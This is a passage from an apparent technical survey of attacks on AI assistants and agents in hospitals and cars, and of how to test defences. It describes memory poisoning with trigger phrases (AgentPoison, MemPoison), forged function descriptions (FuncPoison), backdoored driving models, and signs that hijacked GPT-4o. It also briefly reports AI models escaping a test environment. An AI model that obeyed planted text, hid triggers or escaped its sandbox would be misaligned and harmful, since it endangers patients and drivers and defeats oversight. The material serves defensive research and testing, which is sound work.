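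Existing defences stopped planted instructions but were less effective against a planted note presented as expert consensus. Even with the best defence, the note succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. Yet when asked to check the planted text against the patient's symptoms and test results, the same model rejected it 84% to 89% of the time in records where the attack had worked.

They used that finding to build a defence in which one model separates observations, such as a temperature or a blood result, from judgments, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. If a judgment supports the system's answer, another model checks the judgments against the observations alone. Software deletes any judgments that fail, and the system answers again. The defence cut attack success to between 3.7% and 7.4% and reduced accuracy on clean records by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

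The defence relies on the observations being true. If someone falsifies a heart rate or a blood result, the checker would treat it as evidence and might approve a false judgment that it supports, or even delete a correct diagnosis that contradicts it. Both outcomes are inferences, because Sakib and colleagues' attacker does not falsify observations, but they imply that the defence also depends on the security of the monitors and wearables.

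### Missing alarms and false alarms

*DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) describes an attacker who can change readings on their way from a monitor. The attacker mainly aims to suppress a genuine alarm by keeping the false values within the alarm limits, or to create false alarms until staff stop trusting the monitor. To change the readings, the attacker might intercept unencrypted network traffic, take over the gateway, or impersonate a wireless sensor.

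The researchers tested four patterns: a single spike, a frozen value, a slow drift and a constant offset. A value frozen at 96% would keep the alarm silent while a patient's oxygen saturation fell. A single false reading of 80% could set off the alarm for a healthy patient.

The detector looks for disagreement between sensors and for changes over time. On recordings from intensive-care monitors and wearables, it caught 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points more attacks than the strongest comparable method. The researchers had to add the attacks to the recordings because no public collection contains labelled attacks on real patients' monitors.

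To reduce false alarms, the design includes a filter that discards warnings about readings within normal physiological limits. But Hasan and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows those limits and stays inside them, so the filter could help the attacker by discarding the warnings that matter most. They report that the filter reduced sensitivity very little, perhaps because many of their synthetic attacks went outside the limits.

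A false reading can also come from a device that the main manufacturer didn't make. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, give the example of a system that uses a glucose meter, a phone and cloud software to calculate an insulin dose. The patient may connect a different company's meter after buying the software. If someone alters the reading before it reaches the software, the software can recommend the wrong dose even if nobody has tampered with the software itself. The researchers built a tool that searches for known flaws in such systems and applied it to five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On average, 63.2% of the flaws it retrieved were relevant, so an analyst would still have to sort the results.

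No study described here tested a language model that summarises falsified patient readings, so the following example is inference. Suppose falsified readings show a patient's oxygen saturation at exactly 96% for three hours, which is unlikely in a living person. A nurse looking at a graph might notice the flat line. An assistant writing the morning handover note might summarise the same readings as "oxygen saturation stable overnight", and someone who read only the note would have no reason to suspect them. If the note then enters the patient's record, another assistant may retrieve it a week later and treat it as a clinical observation.

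Spurious alarms could also do harm. If an assistant reads records of forty false alarms, it may report that the sensor seems loose, and staff may then ignore the next alarm even if it is real. The assistant's summary might also help staff, for example by pointing out that a nurse recorded blue lips while the monitor showed normal oxygen. That depends on the model and on whether the software gives it both records.

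As with falls at home, the assistant should not be able to silence an alarm, and the monitor should trigger its own alarm from the raw readings. The summary should link to the graph and report frozen values, gaps and disagreements, which ordinary software can detect. Detecting a false drift that looks natural would still require an independent measurement, such as one from a second oximeter on another finger.

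### Assistants that read device manuals

Hospital technicians already have prototypes that answer questions from equipment documents. *Empowering Medical Equipment Sustainability in Low-Resource Settings* (2026) describes one based on GPT-3.5 Turbo that retrieves passages, looks up error codes, reads logs and draws up maintenance schedules. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of attacks on an assistant that reads medical-device manuals, so the last two columns of this table are inferred from tests on other documents.

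| Earlier finding | Does it apply to device manuals? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A document that repeats a likely question is easy to retrieve | Probably | Error codes make technicians' questions predictable |
| Models accept false values presented as corrections | Probably | Manufacturers issue genuine corrections |
| Models can reject a planted medical judgment when they check it separately | Less well | The check needs patient findings and medical knowledge, and a model may know neither the correct pressure setting for a pump nor a way to work it out |
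| Distance from trusted documents reveals planted ones | Uncertain | A device may have only one manual, and its new pages may look unusual too |
| 94.4% of planted messages changed a chatbot's advice | The number does not | The text was in the patient's message, and the models were small |

In a fairly simple test, researchers could change one value on a page in a copy of a hospital's manual library, ask the assistant questions that technicians have really asked, and record separately whether it retrieves the page, repeats the false value and cites the page. They could use a harmless value, such as the colour of a replacement filter, and keep the assistant away from working equipment.

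Until someone does this, a hospital can keep the same kind of approved list that a building does, if it gets each manual directly from the manufacturer. The assistant should show the original page beside any setting it quotes. A technician should also confirm the device's model and software version, because a genuine manual for the wrong version can be just as misleading.

### What regulators ask for

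Hasan and colleagues report that the FDA requires new device submissions to include a cybersecurity plan and a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in a product. A hospital can learn from this list which retrieval software a device uses, but the list would not normally include clinical notes that arrive later or guidelines that staff upload. If a device retrieves text, its manufacturer would therefore need a cybersecurity plan that covers who can add that text, how the device checks it and how staff can remove it. This is an inference from the requirements, not a stated FDA rule.

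*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes using a model to help manufacturers connect safety claims to design files, test reports and complaints. Experts would review the result. The project has not yet tested the idea.

Human review is the main safeguard in Utah's Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) answered a call to suspend the programme by stating that a licensed physician reviews every refill in the first phase. The department describes the pilot as a controlled test under a temporary relaxation of its rules, so the pilot does not set a general standard for medical devices.

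Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems*, recommend that hospitals let an assistant draft discharge instructions and prepare changes to a patient's medicines, but require a clinician to approve them before the medication list changes. They also recommend giving the model access only to the data and functions it needs. To catch a planted note or a false reading, the clinician has to see where the assistant's recommendation came from. A doctor who reads only the assistant's summary may approve a dose because of a blood result that the laboratory never reported.

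## Vehicles

A driver has far less chance than a doctor to check what an assistant has just said, because a car at 110 km/h covers about 60 metres in two seconds. A doctor who doubts an assistant's summary can look up the blood result.

Cars can contain two kinds of systems built on language models. A cabin assistant talks to the driver and reads messages, the owner's manual, online services and the vehicle's status. A driving agent decides how the car should move. In a typical research design, software turns sensor data into a written description of the traffic, the agent retrieves similar situations from records of past driving, and a language model plans the next manoeuvre.

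The attacks on driving agents described below all targeted research prototypes rather than cars on sale. For cabin assistants, the nearest evidence from a product is the series of attacks on Google's Gemini through invitations and phone notifications.

| Surface | System | Who can write to it | Evidence that it can mislead the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and calendar entries | Cabin | Anyone who can contact the driver | Shown on a deployed phone and home assistant; inferred for cars |
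| Owner's manual and service documents | Cabin | The manufacturer, and anyone who can alter the file | Inferred from laboratory tests on other documents |
| Online services, such as charging or parking | Cabin | The service, the businesses it lists, and their reviewers | Inferred |
| Vehicle status and fault messages | Cabin | The car's own computers, workshops, and intruders on the car's network | Inferred |
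| Speech | Cabin | Passengers, callers and broadcasters | Inferred from laboratory tests on other devices |
| Saved preferences | Cabin | The assistant, using text from any of these sources | Shown on a deployed phone assistant; inferred for cars |
| Past driving situations | Driving | Developers, data suppliers, and the car itself if it saves new ones | Shown in a laboratory with recorded driving |
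| Function descriptions | Driving | Developers and software suppliers | Shown in a laboratory with recorded driving |
| Signs and other visible text | Driving | Anyone who can put up or hold a sign | Shown on recorded images and a small robotic vehicle |
| Speeds and positions of nearby vehicles | Driving | The car's sensors, and anyone who can send it false traffic data | Shown in a laboratory with recorded driving |

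Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, name Tesla and General Motors among the manufacturers that have experimented with conversational assistants. The functions a cabin assistant can control depend on the car model and may change with a software update. An analyst therefore needs a list of functions for the exact car and software version, including which ones work while the car is moving.

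### Poisoned memories of past drives

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an early memory-poisoning attack called AgentPoison. Its targets included Agent-Driver, a research driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, and EHRAgent, which answers questions about electronic health records by writing code.

The attacker adds a few records to the driving agent's memory, each containing a short trigger phrase. When the phrase appears in a later query, the query's embedding moves to a region that contains almost only the planted records, so the system retrieves them. Without the phrase, the agent retrieves genuine records and behaves normally. The planted records changed its accuracy on ordinary queries by less than one percentage point.

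Chen and colleagues made the 20 planted driving records from genuine situations in which stopping was correct. They added only the phrase, so that the model would associate it with stopping. Because the records contained no wrong manoeuvres, a search of the memory for dangerous advice would not have found them.

They measured three stages separately. The ranges cover two language models and two types of retriever.

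| Stage | What counted as success | Driving agent | Health-record agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Every record the system retrieved was a planted one | 78–84% | 97–100% |
| Action | After successful retrieval, the agent chose a sudden stop, or decided to delete a patient's data | 65–95% | 8–98% |
| Final effect | The planned path strayed too far over three seconds, or the agent wrote a deletion command | 55–60% | 54–69% |

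The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, but that figure matches only the retrieval stage. The final effect occurred 63% of the time across all three agents.

The final effect for the driving agent is a change in its planned path, not a crash. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the path strayed that far without an attack. Long and Li (2025) later tested the same agent in *FuncPoison* and found that, without an attack, its plan hit something or strayed more than 3 metres from the human driver's path in 15.5% of scenes. The two studies define straying differently, but ordinary planning errors probably account for some of the 55–60%.

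In the health-record results, the Llama 3 agent decided on deletion after retrieval in only 8% to 22% of cases, yet the deletion command appeared in 66% to 69%. The command was supposed to follow from that decision. The paper does not explain the gap, so the final figure for that agent needs caution.

EHRAgent's memory originally held only four records. Almost every attack Chen and colleagues tried worked against a memory that small, which supports the earlier inference that small knowledge bases are easier to poison. They therefore added 700 records to make the test harder. They then planted two records, about 0.3% of the total, although they report a poisoning rate below 0.1%.

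To carry out AgentPoison, an attacker has to write to the memory, know the embedding model or a similar one, and get the trigger phrase into a query. The last step is difficult in a car because software writes the traffic description. Chen and colleagues inserted the phrase themselves.

### Memories that rewrite what they store

AgentPoison's records went into memory exactly as the attacker wrote them. Many newer agents select what seems worth keeping, rewrite it and merge it with older entries. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) tested how much this matters in personal, medical and financial assistants, each with 2,000 genuine memories.

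With plain storage, AgentPoison changed the answers to 43–72% of the questions that contained its trigger. With three memory systems that select and rewrite what they store, it changed 0–31%. The software often dropped the trigger, reworded it, or stored it separately from the false claim. Wang and colleagues designed an attack to withstand this rewriting. Its trigger resembles a name, which rewriting software tends to leave alone, and it succeeded 77–95% of the time against the same three systems. The attack needed one planted memory and no direct access to the store.

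Genuine records in an agent's memory can sometimes make a false one less effective. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used ordinary questions to teach a health-record agent to fetch the wrong patient's data. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it already held six genuine records, two of them about the same patient. The test covered only one pair of patients, so the exact figures may not generalize.

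Wang and colleagues found no such protection, as their attack's retrieval rate stayed above 95% when the number of genuine memories rose from 1,000 to 7,000. The results probably differ because Sunil and colleagues' false record had to compete with genuine records about the same patient, whereas no genuine record contains an attacker's trigger phrase. If so, adding genuine records would help against false facts but not against attacks that use a trigger phrase.

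Deleting the first planted memory may not end an attack. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text in one tool result and then let agents continue with a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible. In some cases the original entry stayed in memory and the agent kept retrieving it. In others the agent acted on the entry and saved a record of what it had done, which stored the instruction a second time. Cleanup after an attack should therefore also cover the memories the agent wrote after the planted one.

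Some published attacks would be easier to stop. The one in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a harder trade-off, in which saving and retrieving more memories helps an agent with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Existing defences against prompt injection cover only some of these opportunities.

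None of the experiments in MemPoison, MemoryDojo or Sunil and colleagues' study included a driving agent. Their relevance to cars depends on whether the car saves new experiences. Agent-Driver's 23,000 experiences came from a published dataset, so an attacker would have to go through the people who compile or install it. A car that adds its own drives to memory would also store material it encounters on the street.

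### Attacks through the software supply chain

A driving agent calls functions from a shared library to get information, such as the likely path of the vehicle ahead. It chooses which function to call by reading a short description of each. In Long and Li's threat model, an attacker can add functions to the library or change their descriptions, perhaps by compromising a software supplier, but cannot change the model or its standing instructions.

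The agent called the planted function 18% of the time when its description was plain and 98% of the time when the description imitated the format of a genuine function call. The function then returned false traffic information, which other agents in the system accepted and used.

Long and Li tested Agent-Driver and a second research system, AgentThink, on nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore.

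| Measure | Agent-Driver, no attack | Agent-Driver, attacked | AgentThink, no attack | AgentThink, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human driver's path | 1.46 m | 10.52 m | 1.57 m | 9.86 m |
| Planned paths that hit something | 0.25% | 4.58% | 0.31% | 3.57% |
| Paths that hit something or strayed more than 3 m | 15.5% | 86.3% | 16.3% | 84.2% |
| Paths that hit something or strayed more than 6 m | 2.5% | 82.3% | 2.4% | 79.5% |

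The 6-metre row gives a clearer contrast than the paper's headline figure of 86.3%, because the undisturbed system rarely strays that far. Fewer than 5% of the attacked plans hit anything. The real collision rate could be higher or lower, because the scenes were recordings, so other drivers could not react to the car and the agent could not correct itself a moment later.

The attacker in this experiment supplied both a working function and a misleading description. An attacker who can install code in a car's driving software may have more direct ways to cause harm. The attack is more useful where developers review code carefully but treat descriptions as harmless comments.

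Long and Li tried eight defences based on warnings, rewording or extra instructions. The attack still succeeded at least 78.7% of the time at the 3-metre limit. A manufacturer could instead protect the library with approved hashes, as a building can protect its manuals, but a file that was already malicious when approved would still get through. Long and Li did not test the hash defence.

An attacker can also supply the model. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie et al., 2024) describes an attacker who trains a driving model to misbehave when it reads certain words, then publishes it for download. The attacker also adds accurate records containing those words to the planner's knowledge base. Neither the records nor the traffic would look suspicious to a reviewer.

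On nuScenes, this attack succeeded every time the system retrieved a planted record, but only 35.5% of the time overall because the system often failed to retrieve one. In a simpler highway simulator, Jiao and colleagues wrote the record to match a rare and very specific situation, and the attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. Ten harmless examples in the context did not protect GPT-3.5 after this training. A threat model for a driving agent should therefore include whoever trained the language model, even if they cannot write to the knowledge base.

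### Signs that give orders

Text can mislead a driving agent even if the agent has never stored it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed misleading signs to vision-language models, which accept images as well as words. One model chose driving actions from recorded street photographs. Others controlled simulated drones that had to find a safe roof for an emergency landing or track down a police car. The researchers also printed signs for a small robotic car that drove itself through the halls of a campus building, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

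The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three tests used images that the researchers had not used when designing the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone search | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
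| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL looks more resistant, but it was also less reliable. In the driving test, it gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even when no sign was present. Both models are now old, and these results don't show how a current model would perform.

In the robotic-car test, another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o identified the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, but still told it to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

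The sign's colours mattered as well as its wording. In the landing test with GPT-4o, signs in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% after Burbano and colleagues adjusted the colours too.

Text on a sign enters the model's context through the camera rather than through retrieval, so it does not have to outrank any stored passage, and a list of approved documents has no effect on it. It leaves the context when the sign goes out of view. A car cannot ignore all unfamiliar writing, because road workers also hold up signs. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the agent must judge whether an instruction is appropriate for its surroundings and its task.

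The text could become a stored memory if the agent saved a description of the drive that included the sign's wording:

attacker puts up a sign → camera reads it → agent saves the drive → agent retrieves the drive on another day

The planted text would then remain in memory after the sign was gone. If a fleet shared its memories, the text could also reach cars that had never been on that street. A sign might even supply the missing trigger phrase for AgentPoison. All three are inferences, since Burbano and colleagues did not test stored memory. One precaution would be to save only each sign's type, chosen from a fixed list, and discard its words.

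Wang and Liu changed a single value describing nearby vehicles, such as their sideways speed, in the input to a language model that predicted where a car on a motorway would go. The error in the predicted positions rose by 29%. A version of the model that explained its reasoning was less affected by the false values. An attacker might change such values by interfering with sensors or with the messages that vehicles and roadside equipment exchange. The model made predictions from recorded traffic and did not control a car.

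### Harm without control of the steering

A cabin assistant with no access to the steering or brakes can still affect both by influencing the driver, as in two of Stappen and colleagues' car examples, constant questions and a false engine warning. These examples come from a threat-modelling exercise, not from incidents, and the rest of this assessment is also inference.

A text message could cause a vehicle's language model to give a false warning. When the driver asks to hear new messages, the model might read one that contains instructions to say the battery is overheating and advise the driver to stop at once.

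outsider writes the message → assistant reads it → assistant warns the driver → driver stops on the hard shoulder

The in-car assistant uses the same voice to read out messages and to report on the car, so the driver has no easy way to tell where a claim comes from. Wang and Liu describe how language models can also turn traffic messages from other vehicles into spoken advice. A falsified message about an obstruction ahead could then sound as if it came from the car's own sensors.

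The safest design would leave warnings to ordinary software that reads the car's own fault codes. These warnings would have their own sound and dashboard symbol. The assistant could explain an active warning but never create one. An owner who knew this could discount a spoken alarm that had no symbol on the dashboard.

False reassurance may be worse than a false alarm. If an altered page in the service documents describes a brake warning as a harmless sensor fault, the assistant might tell a driver who asks about the symbol that there is no need to stop. The assistant should therefore give the manufacturer's fixed wording for any warning that affects safety, and should not be able to silence or downgrade the warning.

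Distraction is harder to prevent because each question or remark can be reasonable on its own. A planted preference might make the assistant ask for confirmation of every turn, or give long answers at junctions. Ordinary software could limit how often and how long the assistant speaks while the car is moving, and postpone anything that can wait. The limit would have to apply to security checks as well. A request to confirm an action can protect a homeowner from a planted command, but on a motorway it distracts the driver, who may say yes just to make it stop. If an action is neither urgent nor easy to reverse, the assistant should wait until the car is parked.

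## Testing a system and reading the results

Many of the attack paths described for buildings, factories, clinics and vehicles are inferred from a design. A test can show whether one of them works on a particular system. A successful attack might move a damper or silence an alarm, so the tester needs a copy of the system that cannot reach any equipment.

### An isolated copy with simulated equipment

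The copy should have the same model, standing instructions, retrieval settings and permissions as the working system. Simulated sensors supply the readings, and simulated actuators record each command without moving anything. The simulated controller should also apply the real one's limits and priorities. Otherwise the tester may count a command that the real building would have ignored, like Verush's lighting command.

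The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a security-testing industry association, has written guidance on testing products that protect AI agents. The June draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) calls for synthetic or approved data, outside services that the tester controls, and a reset of memory, files and conversations between independent trials. Memory-poisoning tests are an exception to the reset because the planted text has to survive from one session to the next. AMTSO adopted the guidelines on 2 September, according to its *Documents* page.

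Before planting anything, the tester should confirm that the isolated copy cannot connect to the building's network or use its passwords. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Following a harmless marker

The tester then chooses paths from the map and, for each one, writes down who the attacker is, where the text enters, what causes the system to read it, and what would count as success. The planted text carries a marker, a harmless code or value that appears nowhere else. For the altered air-handler manual in the office building, the marker could be a supply temperature of 16.3 °C. The tester should upload the page as an employee would, because inserting it directly into the database would bypass any checks on uploads.

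| Stage | What has to happen | Where the tester looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | The page enters the knowledge base with the marker intact | The stored passages |
| Retrieved | The page reaches the model | The saved context |
| Followed | The assistant gives 16.3 °C as the normal temperature | The answer |
| Acted on | The assistant submits 16.3 °C as a setpoint | The simulated controller's log |

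An engineer would still have to approve the setpoint. Software cannot measure that step, so it needs a separate exercise with people.

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) shows why the stages matter by tracking a unique code through 950 runs with five models. In one arrangement, an agent read a web page and saved a summary to shared memory, and a second agent used the summary to send a report. The code reached an outgoing message in all 8 runs with GPT-4o-mini, 3 of 20 with GPT-5-mini, and none of 40 with two Claude models.

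The Claude agents had left the code out of the summary, so the second agent never received it. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary from a PDF and Claude Haiku read it, the code got through in 2 of 3 runs. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that Claude Haiku did not always stop an attack as the second agent. A team that knew only the final score might switch to a cheaper summarising model and unknowingly lose its protection.

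### Clean runs and genuine commands

In a clean run, the tester asks the same question without the planted text to measure how often the attacker's intended result happens anyway. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in long documents, one model met the attacker's goal in a paper-reviewing task 3% of the time with no attack.

Clean runs also expose broken tests. GPT-5-mini had a 0% attack success rate in Wang's PDF experiment, but only because it did not open the PDF in any of its 18 runs. The score was not evidence that the model was secure, and Wang excluded those results.

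The test also needs genuine commands that resemble attacks, such as a work order requesting a new setpoint or a correction from the manufacturer. An assistant that refuses everything, like the always-block system in PromptShield Home, would stop every attack but carry out none of these commands. The tester should therefore report both how often attacks succeed and how often the assistant completes genuine tasks, using the same settings for both.

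Excluded runs can hide failures too. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of software that detects planted instructions in web pages, excludes failed, refused and malformed responses from most of its detection scores. A detector that often gives no verdict on difficult pages could therefore look better than it is, so a report should state how many runs it excluded.

AMTSO recommends recording a model's own refusals separately from attacks that a security product blocked. To measure what a control adds, the tester runs the same attacks with it switched off. Suppose 40 of 100 planted passages change a setpoint without the control, and 4 of those 40 still do with it. A buyer comparing controls needs the share of effective attacks that the control stopped, which is 36 of 40 (90%). The building's owner needs the protected system's overall failure rate, which is 4 of 100 trials (4%).

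### Multiplying the stages

The chance that a planted page leads to an action is

P(action) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(followed | retrieved) × P(action | followed)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate after the first counts only the trials that passed the previous stage. These figures are invented:

| Stage | Trials that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
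| Page planted | 200 | – |
| Stored | 180 | 90% |
| Retrieved | 90 | 50% |
| Followed | 18 | 20% |
| Acted on | 9 | 50% |

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.045, or 4.5%

This experiment's attack success rate is 50%, 20% or 4.5%, depending on the stage and the denominator. AgentPoison's separate rates for retrieval, action and final effect show the same problem in published work.

The multiplication is exact only when all the rates come from the same trials. Multiplying a retrieval rate from one study by a generation rate from another can give a badly wrong answer, because the two studies will differ in the planted text and in the genuine passages competing with it.

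### A small chance, repeated

A planted page can stay in the knowledge base for months, and each question gives it another chance. If the chance of success is p for each query and the queries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each relevant question, independently of the others, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 200 questions is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An assistant that answers ten relevant questions a day would reach 200 in 20 days.

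However, attempts are often not independent. Suppose the 1% average comes from one question in a hundred that always triggers the attack, while the other 99 never do. Asking the dangerous question once would then be enough, while asking one of the safe questions 200 times would carry no risk. Repeating a question may also add little risk if the software is set to give the same answer each time.

Experiments by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show how far off the formula can be. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, NIST staff tried five malicious tasks on an agent built on a 2024 Claude model. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts. The formula would predict almost 100% from the 57% average. The average doesn't show differences between tasks. For example, four tasks that eventually worked and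 one that never did would also give 80%.

Events during an attack can also change the odds. Later queries become more dangerous if the assistant saves the false temperature in its memory, and safer if an engineer notices the first wrong answer, deletes the page and clears the memory. A tester can measure these effects by simulating several weeks of ordinary questions and repeating the whole period from a fresh copy of the system.

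### What a small sample can show

Suppose an attack fails in all 14 trials. The true success rate could still be well above zero. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which 14 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/14) = 0.19, or about 19%

| Trials with no successful attack | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

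If an attack fails in all of n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n when n is large. It therefore takes about 300 trials without a success to rule out a rate above 1%. A 1% rate matters because, over 200 independent queries, the attack has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

When some attacks succeed, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

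[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 60-rule robot study had 17 successes in 20, for which the formula gives (0.946 ± 0.184) / 1.192, or roughly 64% to 95%. Wang's 2 successes in 3 give a range of 21% to 94%.

These limits assume independent trials that represent the conditions of interest. Running 20 questions ten times each produces 200 results, but if each question gives the same result every time, they contain no more information than 20 results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider range of similar questions. Reruns make the estimate for the fixed set more precise, but the precision of the estimate for the wider range also depends on how many different questions the tester used. A building's owner usually cares about the wider range, because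 engineers will also ask questions that weren't in the test.

### Why published rates cannot be ranked

Three results show how different "attack success" can be:

| Result | What counted as success | What the attacker could do | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot rules, 85% | A planted rule reached the context | Add a rule to the knowledge base | 20 test commands |
| Supplier documents, 57.0% | The model's output met the planted instruction's aim | Add text to a document that the model was certain to read | Attacks hidden in documents |
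| Public competition, 0.5–8.5% | The agent took a harmful action and concealed it | See the whole conversation and keep revising the attack | Every attempt, including failed experiments |

The models also differed, so the 85% does not show that robots are easier to attack than the agents in the competition. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, only 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded across all the models, but an attacker who keeps trying needs just one success.

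Other benchmarks define success differently. *AttackEval* (2026) counts an attack as successful when it gets past a filter, regardless of what the model then does. WASP, a benchmark described in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), separates partial progress from completing the attacker's goal.

Repeating an attack can raise or lower its reported success rate, depending on whether one success is enough or every attempt must succeed. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 99.9%, and the chance that all ten work is about 0.1%. BrowseSafe++ counts a case as a success if any attempt works and reports first-attempt results separately. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that a reported rate can fall sharply when an attack must work repeatedly, in up to ten evaluations.

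Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. One earlier study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which had 392 chances per request, and 31% for a rival method that had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent another study's unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. This was close to the 88% that study reported for its best jailbreak, although the two used different scoring systems. Testers should therefore measure how often repeating the unmodified request succeeds before they credit a jailbreak method.

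A fair comparison runs the same attacks on both systems, with the same goal, attacker access, number of attempts and scoring method.

### Attackers who know the defence

According to *AutoPI* (2026), most published success rates for prompt injection still come from a fixed set of attacks. Developers can learn to block these attacks without stopping a real attacker who changes the wording.

Teams from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of an agent's tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The model is old, so neither rate describes a current product, but the method is still useful because testing on held-back tasks shows whether an attack works beyond the examples its designers studied.

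A test report should state what the attacker knew. Bin Munir and colleagues define four levels:

| Level | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the defence |
| 1 | How the defence works, but not its settings |
| 2 | Also which model the defence uses to compare passages |
| 3 | Everything, including its thresholds |

The defence's developers tested it only at levels 0 and 1. A builder could ask a separate team to attack the system at level 1 or above, with an agreed number of attempts or hours. A result such as "no successful attack in three days by two specialists" is more informative than "passed adaptive testing".

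NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. Attacks developed on a weak local model may therefore fail against the real assistant and make it look safer than it is.

An attacker can also get past a defence by using a different route. In Wang's experiments, DeepSeek followed planted text in none of 24 runs when the text was already in memory, but in all 8 when it arrived in a tool's result. The overall rate of 25% doesn't show this difference, so the tester should attack every important source on the map and report each one separately.

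### Who decides whether an attack worked?

The simulated controller's log is usually the best evidence for physical actions. A program can check whether the assistant submitted a value of 16.3 °C. Judging whether a summary misled its reader is harder, and testers often use a second language model for this.

The choice of judge can change the result a lot. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested eight attacks on three models and got average success rates of 68%, 20% and 27% with three scoring procedures, which also ranked the attacks differently. *INFUSE* found a smaller gap for prompt injection, with a success rate of 19.6% when a language model was the judge and 15.4% with rule-based checks. In international joint tests published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), language-model judges were more lenient than people and differed from one another.

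Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's mistakes affect the measured rate:

measured rate = T × true rate + F × (1 − true rate)

T is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and F is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In one example, attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because T and F are 76% and 16% for the first system but 90% and 30% for the second.

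False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is 1%, a judge with T = 90% and F = 5% will report a rate of about 6%, and most of the successes it reports will be false alarms.

As in the supplier-document tests, a marker search can also count a refusal as a success if the refusal quotes the planted text. Wang reports checking all 22 compromised text-based runs by hand and finding no such error, but the results by scenario add up to 49 successes. A better check would have people score a random sample of successes and failures without seeing the judge's verdict. Each model would need its own sample, since a judge may handle one model's style better than another's.

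### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as tested, and an ordinary update can make it out of date. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, adding correct documents made poisoning much less effective, so removing them could presumably make it more effective. If a building's operator deletes duplicate manuals to save space, a planted page that used to be harmless may start changing the system's answers.

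| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model or standing instructions | Following and action, and anything the model writes to memory |
| Embedding model, passage length or number retrieved | Retrieval and every later stage |
| Document set | Retrieval and every later stage, especially for topics that gained or lost documents |
| Tools, permissions or controller limits | Action, including genuine commands |

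Changing the embedding model requires particular care because it alters every similarity score. The rules in the robot study scored so closely that a new model could easily have reordered them.

The tester should keep one set of trials unchanged for comparison and add new trials each time, so that developers cannot just tune the system to the old set. A small change in the results, such as a rise from 2 successful attacks in 50 to 5 in 50, could easily be chance. If a supplier can update its model without notice, the owner should also rerun a short set of trials on a schedule.

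### The evidence a reviewer should see
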